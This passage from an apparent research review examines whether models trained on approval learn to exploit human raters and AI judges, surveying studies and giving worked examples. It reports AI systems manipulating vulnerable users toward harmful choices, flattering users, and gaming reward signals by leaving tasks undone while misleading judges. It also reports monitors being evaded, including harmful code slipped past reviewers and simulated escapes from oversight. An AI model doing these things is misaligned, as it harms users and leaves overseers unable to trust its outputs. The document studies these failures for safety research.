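Ratings can change a model for everyone without a forecast of any individual's approval. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward signal from users' ratings and changed how the model used memory, made its answers more agreeable in general. OpenAI later said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and gave more weight to the users who liked the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and add more personalization features.

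Williams and colleagues tested whether training on ratings could also teach a model to treat users differently. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in repeated rounds, with a language model playing the users and supplying their ratings. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people facing temptations such as drug use or theft. Susceptible users approved when it encouraged them to give in, and the others approved of sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user that contained hints, such as that the person was gullible or made decisions independently.

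Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not present the susceptible users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. In a separate booking task, the researchers had an AI judge filter out harmful conversations before training. The model then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

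In its written reasoning, the therapist model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It may therefore have learned to link a type of user with a type of answer without explicitly forecasting ratings.

An invented example shows how reliable such a link has to be. Suppose that susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time. The others approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. The model encourages a share r of the susceptible users and, by mistake, a share f of the others. If 2% of users are susceptible, this raises average approval when

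0.02 × 0.6 × r > 0.98 × 0.7 × f,

which means that r must be more than 57 times f. Even a model that recognised every susceptible user could afford to misjudge only about 1.7% of the others. The descriptions in the simulation made recognition easy, but real users give much noisier clues.

Later work shows that models can use people's weaknesses without any training on ratings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as a company's website assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself, then instructed it to promote the other one. Fourteen models complied, and 12 used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

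Among the nine open models, the instruction increased such arguments by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject did not face more of these arguments than well-informed ones. The researchers scripted the customers' messages, so the study does not show whether the arguments would work. But Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which real people consulted GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

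### How predictable one person is

Outside such simulations, targeting depends on how well a model can forecast a real person's reactions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and also collected their survey answers. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the study) then predicted each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US opinion.

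| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, with a model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the interview and the survey, the model closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. The additional information did not improve its predictions of choices in economic games played for real money.

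*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from personal data. The researchers gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and compared this "digital twin" with the real person in 19 new studies. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on each question's scale, so random answers scored 62.9%. The twins scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model that knew only demographics and 73.4% for one that knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. Noise in people's answers limits this correlation, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out, but it can't explain why 500 answers added so little to demographics.

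The studies used different models, but their tasks probably explain part of the difference in results. Park and colleagues largely predicted people's opinions from their other opinions, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar situations, such as whether to share a particular article. Judging a new answer from an AI model seems more like responding to an unfamiliar situation than restating a settled opinion.

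Personalized reward models are designed to predict a user's approval directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, one that met a particular user's wishes and one written to ignore them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the answer that suited the user in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Reward models fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, although the data contained only one question per user, so these models had little to learn from.

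Gemini's score is weak evidence about forecasting individuals, because Gemini did not see the user's history. It must have relied on preferences that many users share, or on general quality. Human annotators rated the unsuitable answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the suitable ones 4.9 or more.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a better test. The researchers fit a scoring rule to some of a user's choices, test it on the rest, and compare it with a rule fitted to a random other user and a rule fitted to everyone. Suppose the user's own rule is right 72% of the time, the other user's 66% and the general rule 71%. For a model that has already learned what most people like, personal data then adds only one percentage point, even though the user's own rule beats the other user's by six.

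Experiments on persuasion have also produced conflicting results on how much personal data helps. Jiang and colleagues cite one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. In work by Matz and colleagues (2024), personalised messages did better than generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that tailoring political messages to individuals added little. Tailoring might add little even if models judge individuals accurately, because people may react to political messages so similarly that one message works almost equally well on everyone. A model could then exploit their shared weaknesses without knowing who they are.

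### Preferences and errors of judgment

A model can use an accurate forecast of a user's approval to serve that user, for example by learning to give short answers to people who like them. It can also use the forecast to exploit users' errors of judgment, by winning approval they would withdraw if they knew what they had missed or misunderstood. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, a customer who was short of money had to choose between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund. The assistant clearly exploited the customer by recommending the voucher and giving the customer's lack of money as the reason.

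Other cases are less clear. Suppose a model reads in a woman's profile that harsh criticism makes her give up, and she asks it for comments on her plan to open a café. The plan underestimates the rent by half. The model praises the menu and the location, then suggests in the last paragraph that she check the rent. She gives the answer a thumbs-up. If she checks the rent, the gentle wording has served her well, because blunter criticism might have made her abandon a plan she could have fixed. If the wording leads her to overlook the problem, she approved the answer because she missed it. The answer and the rating are the same in both cases, so training on the rating would reinforce the answer either way.

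## Are AI judges easier to predict than human raters?

An AI judge's verdicts are probably easier to predict than a single human rater's, mainly because its verdicts are more consistent. It is less clear that its mistakes are easier to exploit, since that depends heavily on how good the judge is. No published study seems to have compared the two directly by having models predict both evaluators' verdicts on the same outputs.

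### Forecasting a verdict and exploiting an error

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an AI judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias is whatever the judge consistently rewards apart from quality, such as length or flattery. A model can in principle forecast quality and bias but not noise, and it can exploit only bias. An evaluator can therefore be easy to forecast but hard to exploit, as in this invented example.

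| Evaluator | Variation in scores due to quality | Due to bias | Due to noise | Forecastable at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 85% | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| Human rater | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% |

The AI judge is easier to predict because its scores contain less noise, but the human rater has a larger bias for a model to exploit. The noise in the human's scores would slow this down only briefly, because it mostly averages out over training.

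### Reasons to expect AI judges to be more predictable

AI judges are fairly consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict, so a forecaster who always named the majority verdict would be right 86.4% of the time. For the typical pair, only 4% to 6% of verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so these judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary work.

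Some newer judges are even more consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. When Jev, one of these models, graded the same chemistry answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. Another, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical verdicts in two runs a few minutes apart.

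In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges that compared research ideas gave the same verdict in 82% of cases, while human annotators agreed in 44%. But the annotators expressed opposite preferences in only 10% of cases. In most of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other did not.

A model in training can also get far more verdicts from an AI judge than from people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, so the judge scored at least 1.2 million answers in the longest runs. If one person spent three minutes on each answer, as the story raters hired by Wen and colleagues did, the work would take about 60,000 hours, or thirty years full-time. Reward models trained on human choices can score just as many answers, but they only partly share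 the raters' mistakes.

Many AI judges use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some points. A model that knows the subject can guess much of the list, and also what raises the score when the points are simply added up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase could change it.

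Finally, the judge and the model it scores have usually learned from much of the same text, and they may even be versions of the same model. The model can then use its own assessment of an answer to predict the judge's verdict. This works less well for human raters, because models tend to overestimate what people know.

### Reasons to doubt it

An AI judge's verdicts depend on instructions that the model being scored may never see. When Yagubyan reworded a judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested.

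Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. When they added a few sentences demanding harsh grading, 14 of 17 open models became far too inaccurate to use, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. On a second exam, the same sentences made ten of the models less accurate and seven more accurate, mainly because most models had graded too generously without them. A model that knew about the added sentences would still have struggled to predict their effect. The leading commercial models were much less sensitive to them.

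Developers can also replace a judge, combine it with others, strengthen it or give it fact-checking tools. A model that had learned to predict the old judge would then have to learn to predict the new one.

Human raters are also more predictable than their inconsistency suggests. They share well-known biases, such as a tendency to approve summaries that are only mostly right, and a model's pretraining text contains far more evidence about people than about a recently released judge. On some tasks, human raters are highly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967.

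### Errors that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 81% of questions if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

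Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they give the same answer to 80% of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. This calculation counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to all the options instead of only their final choices.

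Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when accuracy was controlled for (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Earlier studies had found that judges favour their own outputs, and these results show that the bias extends to similar models, so a developer can't remove it just by choosing a judge other than the model being tested.

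Similarity between a model and its AI judge makes verdicts easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge easier to exploit deliberately. If both make the same error, the judge can approve a wrong answer without the model having predicted the verdict. The model could predict the approval from its own assessment of the answer, but it would not detect the mistake. To exploit the judge deliberately, the model has to detect an error that the judge misses, and the more alike the two are, the fewer such errors there will be.

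More accurate models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing models from different developers within each group. They tested open models on multiple-choice questions, so the result might not extend to judging long answers.

A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two decision models, Jev and Decider, with three ordinary AI judges on about 5,000 judgments with human labels. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. For Decider's most confident errors, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive judges from the same three developers also repeated most of these errors.

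Some of these errors may not have been clear-cut. Of Jev's 84 errors, 72 were on work that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases. The judges may also have lacked information about conventions that the human raters knew.

Shared mistakes make a panel of judges easier to predict than its size suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes its nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. A model that has learned to exploit one judge may therefore be able to exploit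 many others.

It is less clear whether AI judges and people have trouble with the same work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which models scored children's short answers to ten exam questions. How well human graders agreed with each other on a question did not predict how well the models agreed with them, but with only ten questions, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. Habibullah and colleagues found some overlap within a single exam, where the best model's remaining errors were concentrated among low-scoring students. Human graders also disagreed more about these students. If AI and human errors differ, a model can't use patterns in people's mistakes to predict an AI judge's mistakes.

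### Training against one judge

The most direct evidence about exploitation comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one judge's scores and then have other judges rescore its answers. A growing gap between the scores is better evidence of reward hacking than a large one, because a judge that is simply more generous produces a constant gap (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026).

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checked the answers against a rubric. Every 25 steps, the researchers had three leading models from different developers recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

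| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge gave about seven times as much mistaken credit as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things an answer had implied but not stated, and accepted statements loosely related to the criterion. The proportions of each kind hardly changed during training.

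Larger models did not exploit the weak judge more. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of mistaken credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. If exploiting the judge depended on predicting it well, the larger models should probably have done so more. Trial and error is a simpler explanation for the exploitation, but all three models are small by current standards.

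A model can earn a misleading score even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training raised a small model's score on medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Both scores came from the same AI judge, which had not supplied the training rewards. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. The researchers attribute much of the decline to a reward that added up separate criteria, so the model could make up for missing the crucial decision by adding easy extras.

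The size of such a gap depends on which judge rescores the answers. A judge from the same family as the training judge also recorded a decline in the medical answers, but a smaller one. When two other judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

Other experiments found no such decline. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that training with each of three judges produced models of similar quality, and a separate judge rated them all better than the starting model. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), training on a rubric brought small improvements that two judges from different model families confirmed without seeing the rubric.

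Few of these experiments had people rescore the answers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) did so on a small scale, with non-expert raters. These raters and four AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
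| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

People called ties more often than the AI judges did. With ties excluded, the AI judges favoured the trained model in 83% of comparisons and people favoured it in 85%, so there is no sign that this training improved the answers only by the AI judges' standards.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and their colleagues tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. They treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained models against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b rescore those models' answers.

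The judges that didn't reason were easy to exploit. Most of the models trained against them eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, but the scores they got from the large model rose at first and then fell. Using a bigger judge only delayed the fall. When models were trained against the best reasoning judges, their scores from the large model kept rising throughout training.

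When the researchers read the answers, they found that the trained model they examined most closely had learned to leave the task undone and add text that misled the judge about the quality of its answer. The large model kept approving such answers even after the researchers changed its instructions to target the pattern. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, which scored it 89.6% for creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

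Rescoring by other AI judges can therefore miss an exploit that works on all of them. The reasoning judges had learned from the large model's written reasoning, which may explain why they shared its weakness. Models also learned to exploit reasoning judges trained without it, but those models did not get high scores from the large model.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it held up when models were trained against it. A judge that had a rubric but did not reason agreed with the large model slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). But when models were trained against the rubric judge, their scores from the large model fell while their scores from that judge were high.

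The trained models were much weaker than the large model they fooled. With the reasoning judges, their scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose quickly, which suggests that they found the exploit by trial and error. This is good evidence that models can exploit AI judges, but weak evidence that they can predict them.

### How to compare the two directly

A direct comparison would need a set of answers with known faults. Human raters and AI judges would score each answer several times using the same rubric. Models of different capability would then use the same number of past verdicts from each evaluator to forecast the rest. The repeated scores would show how consistent each evaluator was and give an estimate of its noise ceiling. The invented results below assume that every answer has an even chance of approval.

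| Evaluator | Noise ceiling | Correct forecasts | Share of the distance from guessing to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 95% | 85% | 78% |
| Human rater | 80% | 72% | 73% |

The model predicts the AI judge 13 points more accurately than it predicts the human raters, mostly because the judge is more consistent. Relative to the highest accuracy possible for each, it predicts the two almost equally well.

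To measure exploitation, the researchers would separately analyze the model's forecasts for answers that the evaluator misjudges. They would also give the model several faulty answers to each question and have it choose the one it expects the evaluator to approve. If the evaluator approved 40% of the model's choices and 25% of faulty answers picked at random, the forecasts would have raised the approval rate by 15 percentage points. Repeating the test with judges from the model's own family and from other developers would show how much of this advantage comes from shared training.

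## Does the model's understanding of the evaluator grow faster than the evaluator's error?

The argument's fourth premise compares the growth of two quantities with different units. A model's understanding of its evaluator is measured by how accurately it forecasts the evaluator's verdicts, while the evaluator's error is the share of tasks it misjudges, so we can't directly compare their growth. But both affect how much approval a model can gain by exploiting its evaluator, and we can compare those effects because they have the same unit.

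The net gain is the difference between the two sides of the condition for when it pays to give up the right answer:

G = e × r − (1 − e) × f.

Here e is the share of tasks that the evaluator misjudges, r is the share of those that the model spots, and f is the share of correctly judged tasks that the model mistakes for misjudged ones.

### Four cases

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

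| Case | e | r | f | Net gain G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.015 |
| Better prediction only | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.042 |
| More evaluator error only | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.166 |

At the starting point, a model that gives a wrong answer whenever it expects the evaluator to misjudge gets 1.5 fewer approvals per 100 tasks than one that stays honest. Better prediction alone adds 5.7 approvals per 100 tasks and more evaluator error alone adds 7.0, but together they add 18.1. The extra 5.4 arises because a model that predicts better also exploits more of the new errors.

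A perfect forecaster has r = 1 and f = 0, so its gain G equals e, the evaluator's error rate. The gain can't exceed e, however large the understanding gap (how much more the model knows about the evaluator and the task than the evaluator knows about the model's output). If an evaluator misjudges 2% of tasks, even a model that foresees every verdict gains only 2 approvals per 100 tasks.

The better the model's forecasts already are, the less it gains from improving them and the more it gains from growth in the evaluator's error. At 10% error, moving to perfect forecasts would add 11.5 points to the poor forecaster's gain but only 5.8 to the better one's. Since G can be written as e × (r + f) − f, each additional point of error adds 0.35 points to the poor forecaster's gain, 0.62 to the better one's and a full point to a perfect one's.

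Setting G to zero gives the error rate above which exploitation benefits the model, f / (r + f). This threshold is 14.3% for the poor forecaster and 3.2% for the better one. If the evaluator halves its error from 10% to 5% while the model improves from the poor forecaster to the better one, exploitation starts to benefit the model (G = 0.011) even though the evaluator has improved. The fourth premise then depends on whether evaluators reduce their error as fast as better prediction lowers this threshold.

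### Where the formula is too simple

The formula leaves out exploits that involve no tradeoff, such as added flattery. Evaluators that give graded scores can reward these exploits a little on every answer.

The formula also treats e as fixed, but a model can raise it by producing work that is harder to judge. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 5% of clearly written programs and 15% of dense ones. A perfect forecaster that switches to dense programs raises its maximum gain from 5 points to 15. The cap depends on how the evaluator would judge everything the model could submit, so the evaluator's error rate on past work may understate it.

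When the model can't do a task, it has no right answer to give up, so the loss term disappears. If 20% of tasks are beyond the model and the evaluator passes half of the model's wrong answers on those tasks, the model gains 10 percentage points regardless of f.

A published error rate can't be used directly as e either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one AI judge wrongly approved 33.6% of incorrect solutions to a set of mathematics problems and wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The formula counts a task as misjudged only if the judge would make both mistakes on it. If the two mistakes are independent, that happens on 0.336 × 0.162, or 5.4%, of tasks. At that rate, the better forecaster would gain from exploitation, but the poor one would not. On another 28% of tasks, the judge would approve both a right and a wrong answer, so the model would gain nothing by switching but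 would have no incentive to get the answer right.

### Larger models against a fixed evaluator

Most experiments address only half of the question, by keeping a flawed evaluator fixed and making the model more capable. In an early example, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the formulas, true performance fell as the networks grew, suddenly in four cases.

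In one traffic simulation, the formula rewarded high average speed, although the researchers wanted short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway smoothly. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but stranded the car's passengers. In the video game, however, larger networks generally did better by both the flawed formula and the true one, because flying well improved both scores. The results show that greater capability can increase exploitation even when agents don't need to predict anyone's judgment.

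Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the large one's score at first rose and then fell, even as the small one's score kept rising. They call this overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

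R(d) = d × (α − β × log d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant β determines how strongly the small reward model's errors eventually pull the score down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5. If β falls to 0.3, it peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10.3. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the small reward models got larger, so better evaluators allowed much more useful training.

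The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly identical. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise substantially faster. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

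The two results may differ because the studies involve different kinds of flaw. Holding up one car to speed up the others takes some skill, so a small agent may never find the trick. A small reward model's errors may be so common that a language model of either size soon runs into them.

Later work mostly agrees with Gao and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for training methods that have no separate reward model, and finds that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the larger models did not exploit the weak judge more than the smallest model did, and they earned more credit from the three judges that rechecked the answers.

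Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a partial exception in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against AI judges with 4 billion, then had a larger judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, rate the stories. When the training judge gave its verdict immediately, larger writers earned higher ratings from the larger judge. When the training judge reasoned first, the largest writer reached the highest peak rating but began to decline soonest, around step 130 of about 460. The writer with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end.

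That would be expected if larger models find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. It is also unclear how well the ratings measure quality. The larger judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its ratings of the models' stories with people's judgments. In one setting, this judge gave high ratings to a model that began 94% of its stories with the same line.

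The result also seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that judges that reasoned were the hardest to exploit. But Liu's best judges had learned from the reference model's written reasoning, whereas Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for reaching the right verdict.

### Fewer mistakes, but harder to catch

An evaluator's error can grow even if the model has no understanding of the evaluator, because a stronger model's mistakes may be more plausible. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve more than 4,400 problems with known answers. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the answers. The judges rejected wrong solutions from strong models much less often than those from weak models, but accepted correct solutions from strong models only slightly more often. Nobody had trained the models against these judges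 or asked them to mislead anyone.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so judges don't necessarily approve more bad work from them. The number of false approvals is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share that the judge misses.

| Model and tasks | Wrong answers per 100 | Share the judge misses | False approvals per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary tasks | 60 | 20% | 12 |
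| Strong model, ordinary tasks | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Strong model, harder tasks | 60 | 40% | 24 |

On ordinary tasks, the judge is twice as likely to miss a given mistake by the strong model, but false approvals still fall by a third. If developers respond to the improvement by giving the strong model harder work, false approvals double.

Tests on fixed tasks tend to show the decline. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents could see only some of the tests for a program. Almost all did well on the visible tests, but weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never disappeared. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less when answering questions about images. The lowest hacking rate, 11.9%, came from the largest model with a reward that took the correct answer into account.

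*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking across coding models released at different times. Models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but GPT-5 and o4-mini hacked more on the nine problems with ambiguous instructions. The paper notes that hacking may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming less common. Results from the benchmarks in NIST's collection that have no honest solution fit that explanation, since more capable models generally cheated more on them.

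Judges may also miss the same errors every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore treats the chance of a false approval as a property of each mistake rather than a fixed rate for the judge. Suppose a judge approves 20% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing, only about 0.03% pass five independent checks. If instead a fifth of the wrong answers always pass and the rest never do, 20% still pass no matter how many checks are added. To measure this, researchers have to test a judge on the mistakes of the model it will oversee, because it may catch artificial errors or another model's errors much more often.

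### Whether evaluators improve fast enough

Larger evaluators are usually better, all else being equal. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter writer received higher ratings when its immediate-verdict judge was larger, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. But size doesn't reliably make up for differences in training. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models from several developers on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward model. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on most types of exploit.

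Collecting more human comparisons also helps, but the returns diminish steeply. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is how far optimisation may move the language model from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further improvement. Doubling performance then requires four times as large a logarithm, which would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted the experiments well, but those used a large reward model in place of human raters.

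There is some evidence that evaluators improve between generations. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested whether 15 models from three generations could tell human writing from text by the same 15 models. Most of the newest models rarely mistook one for the other, although three recent models did worse. But recognising who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality, and an average over all the texts doesn't show whether the newest models' writing was harder to recognise.

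Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison of the two sides in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. They measured skill in Elo points, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead is expected to win about 10 games out of 11. They then compared each model's skill in each role with its general capability, measured by its rating on a public site where people compare chatbots.

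| Game | Opponent's skill as capability rises | Overseer's skill as capability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia: villagers try to find a secret killer | rises | rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate: a judge hears two opposing sides | flat | rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for harmful functions in a program | rises steeply | rises slowly | 10.0% |
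| Wargames: a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping | mostly flat | rises | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates from straight lines fitted to the results. They assume a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger model, whenever that works better than a single check. The figure for Debate looks high only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

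In three of the four games, the overseer's skill rose faster with capability than the opponent's, but oversight still did badly at a large gap. The fitted lines show how both can be true. Let x be the overseer's capability and Δ the opponent's lead. The overseer's advantage in the game is then

(a_G − a_H) + (m_G − m_H) × x − m_H × Δ,

where a_G and m_G are the starting level and slope of the overseer's line, and a_H and m_H those of the opponent's. If both sides improve at the same pace, Δ stays constant and the overseer's position gets better whenever m_G is larger than m_H. Unaided human evaluators don't improve along with the models, so for them x stays the same while Δ grows. Their advantage then shrinks at the rate m_H. In a game where the opponent's line is flat, a larger lead costs them little, but they may already be losing.

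Backdoor Code is the one game in which the opponent's skill rose faster. Stronger models won more often mainly because more of the harmful functions they wrote worked. They were no more likely to get a working function past the reviewer, which is the part of the task that depends most on predicting the reviewer. The success rates are a poor forecast of real oversight because the games are much simpler, and because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but did not train them to do so.

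### Measuring both together

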